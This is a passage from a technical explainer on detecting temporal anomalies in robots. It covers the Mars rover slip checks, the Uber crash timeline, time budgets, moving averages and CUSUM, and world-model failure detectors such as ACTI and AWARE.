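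**Gradual wear** may be invisible even in a complete recording of one run. If the cup arm's gripper takes one millisecond longer to close with each run, no run will look different from the one before. After 500 runs the gripper is half a second slower, a difference of five frames. The engineer has to keep some early runs as a fixed reference, because a baseline continually updated from recent runs would shift with the wear.

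Spirit, Opportunity's twin rover, had a worn wheel of this kind. Maimone and colleagues report that its right front wheel drew more current than the others from the rover's 125th Martian day. The drivers began dragging that wheel to preserve its motor. By mid-2006, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, the wheel was "gone for good". A single frame of all the wheel currents might have raised suspicion, but only a longer record could distinguish a worn wheel from one briefly climbing a rock.

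A single run can contain several of these behaviours. Yu and Qiu planned to give each failed trial one main label, but their published counts add up to far more than one per trial because failed grasps, loops and mismatches usually occurred together. *Failing Forward* treats the earliest meaningful failure as the root cause. An auditor needs all the labels to check which behaviours the monitor catches, and the time of the earliest fault to measure how late the alarm came.

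### Hazardous or only suboptimal

A hazardous behaviour can injure someone or damage something if it continues, while a suboptimal one wastes time or energy, or leaves the job undone. The distinction determines how quickly the monitor must react and whether the robot should stop at once or ask for help.

The final state of a task is a poor guide to hazards. The household benchmark that Rasouli and colleagues studied gives points only for where objects end up. In one example, a robot had to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. It scored 3 out of 4, losing a point for leaving the cabinet open but none for dropping one of the appliances, a mixer, on the way. When the researchers withheld the point for the mixer, the score fell to 2.

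Over 20 chores, the same kind of correction lowered the best policy's average score only from 0.256 to 0.239. This small drop understates the danger because the policy failed most sub-goals, and the correction can only remove points from sub-goals that earned them. In 17 of the 20 chores, the robot at least once violated the safety rules for the objects it was meant to handle, for example by dropping something fragile or leaving a bottle on its side.

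Rasouli and colleagues judge hazards by their consequences and don't treat every contact as a collision. Brushing against a mattress is harmless, but knocking a chopping board to the floor is not. The same approach suits temporal anomalies. A robot that endlessly retries a task wastes time if it is handling a plastic cup, but may break a glass one. A stalled arm is a nuisance, while a mobile robot that stalls in a fire exit is dangerous. The engineer should therefore reconsider the hazard labels whenever the objects or surroundings change.

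### Opportunity in the sand

Wasteful behaviour can also become hazardous simply by continuing. On 26 April 2005, Opportunity was driving backwards across a sandy plain on Mars. According to *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*, a caption from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the rover had covered nearly 40 metres of a planned 90 when its wheels began to slip in a ripple about a third of a metre high. The wheels kept turning long enough to have covered the remaining distance. The rover stopped only after a turn at the end of the drive went wrong.

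At any instant, the rover's wheels were turning as commanded and its estimated position was advancing. Maimone and colleagues report that over the whole drive, the wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres but left churned-up tracks only 2 metres long. The wheels had sunk more than 10 centimetres, and freeing the rover took more than five weeks, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005).

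The rover already had software that could have revealed the problem. Visual odometry tracks features of the ground between two pairs of camera images to measure how far the rover has really moved. But each measurement took nearly three minutes on the rover's slow processor, so the drivers rarely used it on long drives. After the accident they introduced a cheaper compromise, the slip check. The rover drove at most 5 metres without the cameras, then made a 20-centimetre step and measured it visually. If the measured movement was too small a fraction of the commanded one, the drive ended. The quantity being tested is:

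slip = 1 − measured distance / commanded distance

A rover that moves 20 centimetres when commanded to move 40 has a slip of 50%. During the escape from the ripple, slip was around 99%. Maimone and colleagues credit the check with stopping several later drives before the rover dug itself in, so it could continue after a day instead of 39. In a status report on SpaceRef, the rover driver Maxwell acknowledged that the stops slowed the rover down but said they made it safer.

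Despite the check, Opportunity bogged down again in 2006, though less severely. *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) reports that the rover made very little progress in almost 24 metres of wheel spin. That is nearly five times the original 5-metre limit, which suggests that the checks were further apart by then or that they missed the slip.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

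The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and then switched between the two several times before settling briefly on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions. Without them, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

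Each of these readings was plausible on its own, since stationary objects and vehicles in the next lane are ordinary sights. But over several seconds, the label kept changing while her position moved steadily across the road towards the car's path. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay out of concern about false alarms.

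The NTSB named as the probable cause the inattention of the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, allows for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer delays braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The simulation tested the whole new version of the software, so it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

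### Empty taxis in a cul-de-sac

In May 2026, Atlanta residents complained that empty driverless taxis from Waymo were circling through their streets. Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) reported one resident's estimate that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 in the morning, which would be one every 72 seconds. A reporter from WSB-TV (2026) saw only one Waymo circling in mid-morning, with somebody in the driver's seat, but Waymo acknowledged a problem with its routing.

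FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes a video of cars entering the street, turning round at the dead end and leaving. Each manoeuvre was normal, but the behaviour was suboptimal because so many cars repeated it without picking anyone up. If each car made the trip only once, even a temporal monitor inside the car would have detected nothing wrong. To catch this, the operator would need to count visits by empty cars to each street across the whole fleet. Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to fix the routing but gave no technical details, so it isn't clear whether it added such a count.

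### The time budget

Once the list includes the time before harm for each behaviour, the engineer can work out how long the monitor has to gather evidence. Suppose the mobile robot starts drifting towards a staircase and will go over the edge in 4 seconds. If the robot needs 1 second to stop, and the monitor needs 0.5 seconds to compute its score and send the alarm, that leaves 2.5 seconds to gather evidence.

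time for detection = time to harm − time to stop − computing time

= 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 seconds

The longest acceptable detection delay is 3 seconds. This delay runs until the alarm, so it includes computing time, which leaves the monitor 25 frames to recognise the drift at ten frames a second. The engineer should calculate the limit from the shortest plausible time to harm and the longest plausible stopping time, since a limit based on averages would fail in many of the worse cases.

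The interval between checks also uses up time. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* reports checking a humanoid robot's progress once a second, a rate it describes as too slow for rapid movements. At the staircase, evidence that arrived just after one check would go unexamined for almost a second, leaving about 1.5 seconds for detection.

The NTSB's figures allow a similar calculation for the Uber car. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. A full stop within those limits takes roughly 42 metres, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar's first detection came 5.6 seconds before impact, which left 3.5 seconds for detection and computing. The software took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency,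 so it was 0.9 seconds too late even before the braking delay began.

Sometimes the budget is negative. If the cup arm opens its gripper too early at a height of 1.2 metres, the cup hits the floor in about half a second. With the same stopping and computing times as before, the budget is 0.5 − 1 − 0.5, or minus 1 second, so even an instant alarm couldn't save the cup. The monitor has to confirm that the cup is over the shelf before the gripper opens.

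A monitor may have a minute to catch a robot in a harmless retry loop before the wasted time matters, which is long enough to use much slower methods. In 2024, when Agia and colleagues sent video of a robot to a vision-language model, the average response took 14 seconds. Allowing 1 more second to stop the robot, the monitor would have 45 seconds to gather evidence, enough for the cup arm to make seven complete six-second attempts. At the staircase, a 14-second response would arrive ten seconds after the fall, even if the monitor sent its query the moment the drift began.

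## Choosing the window length and how evidence adds up

A temporal monitor often works with a window, which is a fixed number of the most recent frames. The time budget sets the longest window the monitor can wait for. The shortest useful window depends on how faint the anomaly is compared with the ordinary noise in the measurements. Averaging over a window helps because it partly cancels random noise but keeps the effect of a lasting fault.

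### What averaging gains

Suppose the cup arm's monitor computes one anomaly score per frame. In normal runs the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is independent from frame to frame. Then a gripper finger bends slightly, and the average score rises to 0.5 and stays there.

A single-frame test with a 3-sigma limit raises an alarm when the score passes 3. About one normal frame in 741 does this (a probability of 0.00135), compared with about one in 161 after the finger bends. The test therefore takes 16 seconds on average to detect the bend, and it raises a false alarm about every 74 seconds on a healthy arm.

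Averaging over w independent frames leaves the shift at 0.5 but shrinks the noise. The standard deviation of the average, called its standard error, is:

standard error = σ / √w

For 64 frames, the standard error of the average is 0.125, so its 3-sigma limit is 0.375. The shift of 0.5 is four standard errors from zero and one beyond the limit. Once all 64 frames come from after the fault, which takes 6.4 seconds, the average exceeds the limit with probability 0.84. Over the same 6.4 seconds, the single-frame test would catch the fault with probability 0.33. It would also raise a false alarm in 8% of healthy stretches of that length, whereas the average of a healthy stretch exceeds its limit only once in 741 times.

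Averaging over frames can detect a fault that persists, but not one that lies only in the order of the frames, because shuffling the 64 frames leaves their average unchanged. To catch a fault in the order, the monitor has to compute a quantity that compares frames, such as the switching rate, and average that.

### Why the window should be local

A longer average has less noise, but averaging the whole run dilutes faults that last only part of it, as most do. Suppose a disturbance raises the cup arm's score by three standard deviations for two seconds, or 20 of the 600 frames. The average over the whole run rises by only 3 × 20/600, or 0.1 standard deviations. The standard error is 1/√600, or 0.041, so the rise is about 2.4 standard errors, and the average usually stays below the limit. In a 20-frame window that covers the disturbance exactly, the rise is about 13 standard errors.

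Even the single-frame test would almost certainly catch this disturbance, since each of the 20 frames has a 50% chance of exceeding 3. Averaging over the whole run is therefore worse here than testing each frame on its own, and it gives no result until second 60.

Römer and colleagues compared all three approaches on robot policies. When they judged each step on its own, the monitor flagged most of the successful runs and detected failures only slightly sooner. When they added up the scores from the start of the run, accuracy sometimes improved, but the alarms came much later. The running total worked best on tasks where failed runs last much longer than successful ones, so they concluded that it detected failures mainly by their length.

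The cup arm shows why. If a normal frame adds 1 to the total and successful runs take at most 550 frames, the threshold has to be about 550. An arm that is stuck but produces normal-looking frames then sets off the alarm at frame 550, whatever it did before, so the total only measures elapsed time. A sliding window avoided both problems in Römer and colleagues' tests. But they chose each method's window, from 1 to 50 policy steps, using results from the same test environments, so an engineer who has to pick a length beforehand would probably get somewhat worse results.

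A policy step can span several frames. If the cup arm executes ten actions before planning again, one policy step lasts a second, and a window of 50 steps would cover most of the run. It is therefore safer to give window lengths in seconds.

### When neighbouring frames share their noise

The calculation so far assumed that noise is independent between frames, but consecutive frames of a robot video are a tenth of a second apart. A shadow or slight vibration that raises the score in one frame will probably raise it in the next. This kind of correlation was the fault in the earlier worn-joint example, but here it is part of normal operation, and it makes each additional frame less informative than the calculation assumed.

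Suppose the correlation between neighbouring scores is ρ, between scores two frames apart ρ², and so on. The noise in the average then has a variance larger than in the independent case by a factor of about 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …), which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent frames that would carry the same information:

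effective sample size ≈ w (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 9, so 64 frames carry about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.125 to about 0.375. If the engineer raises the 3-sigma limit to match, from 0.375 to about 1.1, the probability of catching the half-sigma shift falls from 0.84 to about 0.05. If the limit stays at 0.375, the monitor raises an alarm in roughly 16% of checks on a healthy arm.

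Matching the original performance would take about nine times as many frames, or 576, which is almost the whole run. A faster camera hardly helps, because at 100 frames a second the same noise would have a correlation of about 0.98 between neighbouring frames, and 6.4 seconds of video would still provide about as much evidence as 7 independent frames.

Real noise rarely follows the formula exactly, so an engineer can instead compute the window average throughout the calibration runs and measure its spread directly. This takes more runs than one might expect, because a 600-frame run contains only nine 64-frame windows that don't overlap.

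### Moving averages, exponential averages and CUSUM

The average used so far is a moving average. With s_t for the score at frame t, it is:

A_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−w+1)) / w

Every frame in the window counts equally, and a frame that leaves the window no longer counts. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of detecting changes in a radio signal, recommends the equivalent moving sum when the distant past should have little influence on the decision. A moving sum suits jitter on the cup arm, because a reversal from ten seconds ago shouldn't count.

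An exponential average forgets gradually. At each frame it mixes the new score with the previous average:

z_t = λ s_t + (1 − λ) z_(t−1)

In an exponentially weighted average, each new frame multiplies the weights of all earlier frames by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.2, the newest frame has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. With independent noise, this average is eventually about as steady as a moving average over (2 − λ)/λ frames, which here is 9. The monitor has to store only one number, while a moving average needs all w scores in its window. The exponentially weighted average therefore suits a small robot with little memory. It also suits a fault with no natural cut-off in time.

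CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence but resets whenever the total would fall below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + s_t − k)

The alarm sounds when C passes a threshold h. The constant k, called the slack, is usually half the shift the engineer wants to detect. In normal operation the score averages 0, so subtracting k pulls C back towards zero. A lasting shift larger than k makes C climb. The reset keeps C from simply tracking elapsed time, as a plain running total does, and the stretch since C was last zero works like a window whose length depends on the data.

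*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control in factories, gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5 in which the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading onwards.

| Reading | Score | Calculation | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.14 | 0.49 + 2.14 − 0.5 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 2.13 − 0.95 − 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.67 − 0.03 − 0.5 | 0.14 |
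| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 + 0.50 − 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.35 + 1.14 − 0.5 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 | 5.91 (alarm) |

Reading 4, taken before the change, has the highest score in the table. No reading passes 3, so a single-reading test with that limit would have raised no alarm. The CUSUM total falls back within two steps of the high fourth reading, then climbs steadily after the change. An exponential average with λ = 0.2 raises the alarm at reading 10, two readings before CUSUM, but only by luck. Over many series, the two methods take almost the same number of readings on average to raise an alarm, according to the chapter's figures.

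| Shift, in standard deviations | Single reading | CUSUM | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

These tests look for shifts in both directions, so the single-reading test raises false alarms twice as often as the one-sided version above. CUSUM and the exponential average detect small shifts about four times as fast as the single-reading test, with fewer false alarms. The single-reading test is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, and according to the chapter, factories often run it together with CUSUM.

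Factory settings would be a poor choice for the cup arm because they would raise a false alarm every 465 readings, or 46 seconds, which is less than the length of a run. By a standard approximation, a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 13.5 would raise a false alarm in about 5% of 600-frame runs and detect the half-sigma shift after about 51 frames.

All of these figures assume independent noise. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, studied data in which each reading is correlated with the one before and a fault can change both the average and the correlation. CUSUM did slightly better than the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. For any given false alarm rate, a particular correlation after the fault made the change hardest to detect. Polunchenko and Raghavan assumed that the engineer knows the size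 of the change in advance, which is rarely true of a robot.

CUSUM also depends heavily on the score it adds up. Mittag and colleagues applied it to the raw state readings of simulated robots and games, measuring how far each reading was from its average over normal runs. CUSUM took an average of 182.5 steps to raise an alarm after a fault began, and its AUROC of 0.740 was among the lowest of the fifteen detectors. This is probably because normal readings stay away from their average for long periods. During a normal landing, for example, a spacecraft is above its average height for the whole first part of the flight, so the total climbs although nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues' earlier *OOD-RL-Bench* mentions that CUSUM can also add up a model's prediction errors, which should stay near their normal level if the model is good.

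### Several windows in parallel

No single window length suits every fault. The table gives the smallest lasting shift, in standard deviations, that a moving average detects with probability 0.84 once its window is full. The last column uses the exact variance because the formula for effective sample size overstates the variance for short windows.

| Window | Time to fill | Independent noise | Correlation 0.8 |
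|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0.1 s | 4 | 4 |
| 4 frames | 0.4 s | 2 | 3.5 |
| 16 frames | 1.6 s | 1 | 2.6 |
| 64 frames | 6.4 s | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 256 frames | 25.6 s | 0.25 | 0.7 |

With independent noise, halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many frames. With correlated noise, lengthening the window from 1 frame to 4 improves detection very little, so running several very short windows side by side is not very useful.

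A monitor can run windows of 4, 16 and 64 frames at once and raise an alarm when any of them passes its limit. A large fault then triggers the short window in under half a second, and a faint one triggers the long window later. Using several windows creates more opportunities for false alarms, so each limit has to be a little higher than it would be if that window ran alone.

*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to every window length. Its algorithm gives the same result as running all those windows simultaneously, but is efficient enough for fast data streams. An engineer who uses it doesn't have to guess the length of the fault. However, the algorithm still looks only for a change in the average of whatever score it receives.

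The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* instead learns from successful and failed runs how much weight to give its short, medium and long averages, so it needs recorded failures. Removing the averages and the switching rate lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13 on two sets of simulated tasks. This is good evidence that memory helps, but it doesn't show that three windows are better than one, because the researchers removed all the memory together.

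Experiments with a single window suggest that the best length depends on the policy as well as the fault. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports the best results with a window of 4 steps for one policy and 8 for another. The second policy also planned a new action chunk every 8 steps. That could be a coincidence, but the replanning interval is an easy first guess. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), very short horizons limited detection, and the delay grew as the monitor used more history. Whether more history improved detection depended on the camera view.

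### The ACTI experiment

Mittag and colleagues made the most careful measurement of what a window adds, in a comparison of fifteen detectors. Their own detector, ACTI (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility), computes its score in three stages, and they tested how much each part contributed.

ACTI first scores each transition from one state to the next. One small neural network takes the current state x_t and the commanded action a_t and predicts how the state will change. A second works backwards, from the next state x_(t+1) and the same action to the state before. Both learn from normal runs only. Assuming that prediction errors follow a normal distribution, ACTI converts each error into a log-likelihood, which is lower the worse the prediction, and subtracts one from the other:

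i_t = log q_f(x_(t+1) | x_t, a_t) − log q_r(x_t | x_(t+1), a_t)

Here q_f is the forward model and q_r is the backward model. A robot's foot hitting the ground is hard to predict in either direction, so a large error there need not mean a fault. The researchers hoped that the subtraction would cancel out errors from normal events like this.

The second stage calibrates this number against what is normal at the same step of the run:

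z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from 20 further normal runs. ACTI uses the size of the deviation because a fault can raise or lower i_t. On Breakout, the raw difference had an AUROC of 0.491, no better than chance, while the deviation from normal had 0.922.

In the last stage, ACTI takes an ordinary moving average of the latest L values of z, with L fixed at 20 before the main tests.

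The six test environments were LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout and three simulated walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). The researchers trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the procedure for every policy. The fifteen detectors were ACTI, three variants of it and eleven established methods. Averaged over the four faults common to all environments, ACTI had the highest AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM, the best of the established methods. They raised the alarm about equally quickly, ACTI after 11.1 steps and PEDM after 12.5, but ACTI scored each transition in less than a hundredth of the time.

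The researchers tested window lengths (L) of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps at the middle of five fault severity levels. With L = 1, which means no averaging, AUROC was 0.929 and the average delay was 2.2 steps. Increasing L to 20 raised AUROC to 0.969 but lengthened the delay to 6.2 steps. A window of 5 kept most of the accuracy with a shorter delay, and the researchers suggest 5 to 10 steps where speed matters.

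A 20-step window delays the alarm by only four steps because the average can cross the threshold before the window fills with faulty steps. If z behaves like the absolute value of standard normal noise, it averages 0.8, and only 5% of 20-step averages exceed about 1.02. When a fault raises z to 4, each faulty step adds 0.16 to the average, which passes 1.02 on the second step, though fainter faults take longer.

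The lenient alarm threshold makes these delays shorter. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of normal steps exceed it, which would mean some 30 false flags per run on the cup arm. A robot that stops at the first alarm needs a stricter threshold, which would lengthen the delays. With L = 1, a useless detector with independent scores would "detect" a fault after 20 steps on average by chance.

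Comparing forward and backward predictions, the idea behind ACTI's name, brought no measurable benefit. A forward-only version with the same calibration and averaging had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference well within chance. It also raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner, a statistically significant difference. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the calibration had already removed the ordinary difficulty the subtraction was meant to cancel, or that the two models made related errors. They recommend the forward-only version.

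The parts that did help were the 20-step window (0.040), the commanded action (0.010) and the calibration by step (0.009). ACTI's lead over PEDM, 0.041, is about as large as the window's contribution. PEDM scores each transition separately, so averaging its scores over a window might close much of the gap, though the paper doesn't report such a test. The lead was largest for the faintest faults, where ACTI had 0.923 and PEDM 0.827, and shrank to 0.01 or 0.02 for the strongest. Averaging would produce this pattern, since strong faults are easy to detect without it.

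All the experiments are simulated, with faults that the researchers added at a known moment. Real sensor noise may be more strongly correlated, in which case using 20 steps would help less.

### When the window is the wrong length

A window that is too short misses slow drift. Suppose the cup arm drifts by 1 millimetre per second and each position reading has independent noise of 1 millimetre. The monitor compares the average position in the second half of its window with that in the first half. In a one-second window, the halves differ by 0.5 millimetres, less than one standard error. In a five-second window, they differ by 2.5 millimetres, almost nine standard errors. The longer window contains more drift and averages out more of the noise, so the evidence grows faster than the window length.

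Gradual faults were hard for ACTI too. In one LunarLander test, ACTI's AUROC was 0.805 when the researchers exaggerated every movement of the craft from one step to the next. It fell to 0.724 when they introduced the same change gradually over 200 steps. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a gradual fault has little effect at first. On Breakout, the best detector of gradual change computed averages, spreads and step-to-step differences over a window, and its AUROC was 0.847 to ACTI's 0.808.

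Retry loops need even longer windows, because a two-second window contains only part of one six-second attempt. To recognise three failures, the monitor needs either a window of 200 frames or a list of the times of recent attempts, which is much less data to store and process.

A window that is too long detects a fault too late. The mobile robot drifting towards the staircase had 25 frames to gather evidence. With independent noise, a 25-frame average detects a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in that time with probability 0.84. A 64-frame average does so with probability 0.31, because 39 of its frames still come from before the drift. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8, even the 25-frame window needs a shift of more than 2 standard deviations. When the shortest window that could detect a fault is longer than the time available, the engineer has to find a measurement that shows the fault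 more clearly, or slow the robot down.

A window of any length also misses causes that occurred before it starts. Suppose the cup arm skips the barcode reader at second 20. At second 55, a 64-frame window starts at about second 49 and contains only a normal approach to the shelf. An exponential average or CUSUM wouldn't help, because moving straight to the shelf never raised the score. Detecting this fault requires the task-stage flag.

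Gradual wear takes longer than any single run, but the same arithmetic works with one reading per run. For example, the gripper that closes one millisecond more slowly each time might have a closing time that normally varies by 20 milliseconds. With a fixed reference from early runs, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM total would pass the threshold after about 24 runs, ignoring noise. By then the gripper would be 24 milliseconds slower, which is a quarter of a frame, so the timing has to come from the gripper's controller instead of the camera.

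## Predicting what should happen next and measuring the error

Prediction error is more useful than a single-frame score for detecting events that happen in the wrong order, because it depends on whether the current frame follows from the frames and commands before it. Averaging the single-frame score over a longer window doesn't help with these faults.

A world model is a program that predicts future observations from past ones and from the robot's actions. To train one, the engineer cuts each normal run into overlapping pieces. Each piece contains H consecutive frames x, the actions a commanded at those moments, and the frame that came next. The model f learns to predict that next frame from the rest:

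x̂_(t+1) = f(x_(t−H+1), a_(t−H+1), …, x_t, a_t)

During a run, the monitor computes this prediction, waits for the real frame and measures the gap:

error_(t+1) = ‖x_(t+1) − x̂_(t+1)‖

With camera images, the monitor usually compares encoded vectors instead of pixels.

Many models output both a best estimate and a standard deviation for each number they predict. The average of these standard deviations can serve as a second anomaly score, which is available before the next frame arrives. It should rise when the recent history is unlike the training runs, but this isn't guaranteed, because a neural network can output small standard deviations even for inputs unlike its training data.

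Suppose the cup arm starts every normal run with its gripper closed, 10 centimetres above the cup. At second 8 the camera records almost the same image, so a nearest-neighbour detector matches it to the opening frames of normal runs and gives it a low anomaly score. But the gripper closed around the cup a second earlier, and the policy has since commanded it to rise at 10 centimetres per second. In normal runs the cup rises with the gripper, by 1 centimetre per frame. If the model's errors in predicting the cup's height normally have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, a cup that stays on the table produces an error of five standard deviations in the first frame of the lift.

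In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the same ambiguity. An object resting on a table is normal before a grasp, evidence of a missed grasp after a lift command, and correct once the robot has put it down.

The error may disappear after a second of lifting, once the history shows the gripper rising without the cup and the model correctly predicts that the cup will stay where it is. A prediction made ten frames ahead, just before the lift, would by then be wrong by 10 centimetres. Longer predictions therefore give clearer evidence of a missed grasp, but they also give the model's own small errors more time to accumulate.

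### A monitor for a two-armed robot

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, so the recordings show human control rather than a policy. The monitor received images from the gripper cameras, 52 readings from the robot's body and 41 command values.

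The researchers compressed the images with an existing NVIDIA image encoder, so they had to train only 569,700 parameters, about a twentieth as many as the rival neural networks needed. The model takes a fixed window of past frames and commands and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the next compressed image. The researchers don't state the window's length. They tested both the prediction error and the average standard deviation as anomaly scores.

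They smoothed every score with a weighted average over 50 samples, giving the newest the most weight, and then took the highest value in the run. Fifty samples cover less than a second if the monitor scores every frame of the 60-frame-per-second video, but more than five seconds at nine scores a second, a rate that every method exceeded on a powerful graphics processor.

The first test was a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. The researchers recorded 512 normal runs and 2,048 in which they had recoloured the block or reduced its friction. The model's uncertainty was generally higher in the altered runs. The friction runs are the better test of a temporal monitor, because a slippery block looks normal and differs only in how it moves, while a new colour is visible in a single frame.

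The real-robot experiment used 83 normal runs for training and held out 14 more, half to set the threshold and half for testing. This was repeated with 32 random splits. The test also included nine failed runs, and in most of them the robot dropped the cable.

| Score | Input before smoothing | Normal runs passed | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | history | 87.9% | 95.1% |
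| World-model prediction error | history and next frame | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Improbability of the frame (logpZO) | one frame | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Distance to nearest normal frame | one frame | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Error in reconstructing the frame | one frame | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Distance to nearest cluster | one frame | 66.9% | 34.4% |
| Smoothness of movement | sequence | 64.7% | 25.3% |
| Random numbers | none | 55.3% | 25.7% |

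The world model's uncertainty caught far more failures than the distance to the nearest normal frame. Every method used smoothing, so smoothing doesn't explain the difference. Ward and colleagues attribute the lead to the model's use of history, but the score for single compressed frames, in the third row, weakens that explanation. It caught 91.3% of the failures, and with nine failed runs, the 3.8-point gap is a third of one run. A dropped cable is often visible in one image, so this test couldn't show that history was necessary. The smoothness score, which does use a sequence, did no better than random numbers.

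Uncertainty also caught more failures than prediction error. The researchers suggest that a prediction can match the next frame by chance even when the situation is unfamiliar. That explanation is plausible, but the difference is again less than one run.

### Noisy measurements

In the previous study, many of the readings came from the robot's own sensors. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) wanted to monitor machines whose internal sensors are missing or off limits in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*. They tested a small crane with a load swinging on a cable, using cameras to estimate its position and two hand-tracking cameras to estimate the operator's commands.

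Their system uses the past 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds at 20 steps a second, and computes two scores. The first is the prediction error averaged over 20 steps. The second measures how far the crane's estimated physical properties, such as the strength of each motor, have moved from their values in normal runs. A second network estimates these properties from the same history. The researchers trained both networks in simulation on cranes with randomly varied motors and loads.

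They then recorded 240 runs of the real crane with five operators. In 80 runs nothing was wrong, in 40 something struck the load or cable, and in 120 one motor ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. A mildly slowed motor is a temporal anomaly because the crane passes through the same positions but takes longer.

The table gives average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. The motion-capture column uses accurate position measurements, and the last column uses only ordinary cameras and hand tracking.

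| Score | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mahalanobis distance of one reading | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Prediction error | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Change in estimated properties | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Noise makes the prediction error half as useful, because even a perfect prediction will differ from an inaccurate measurement. The estimate of the crane's properties uses 3.2 seconds of readings, so much of the noise cancels, but it is slower, taking about 4 seconds to settle after a motor weakens. The estimated properties mostly reveal mild slowdowns, while the prediction error is better at detecting collisions and severe motor failures. Using only cameras, the system also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases.

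The cup arm's joint sensors are accurate, so its monitor could rely mainly on prediction error for the arm. The cup's position comes from a camera, so estimating it over several seconds may be worth the delay.

### Force and motion in short windows

A related method reconstructs a window of readings instead of predicting the next ones. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If the network has learned only from normal windows, it should rebuild abnormal ones badly. The reconstruction error of a whole window can reveal a fault in the order of its readings.

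*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to force, position and velocity readings taken 500 times a second. Earlier monitors often used hidden Markov models, which treat a task as a chain of unobserved stages, and flagged sequences of readings that were improbable under the model.

The researchers tested one robot plugging in a stove cable, another driving screws into a battery housing and a third polishing metal. The results varied greatly between faults.

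| Task | Fault | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | A person pushes the arm | 1.00 |
| Cable | No plug in the gripper | 0.99 |
| Cable | Rotated plug | 0.98 |
| Cable | Displaced workpiece | 0.78 |
| Screw | Blocked hole | 0.96 |
| Screw | Missing screw | 0.52 |
| Polishing | A person pushes the arm | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Displaced object | 0.37 |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 |

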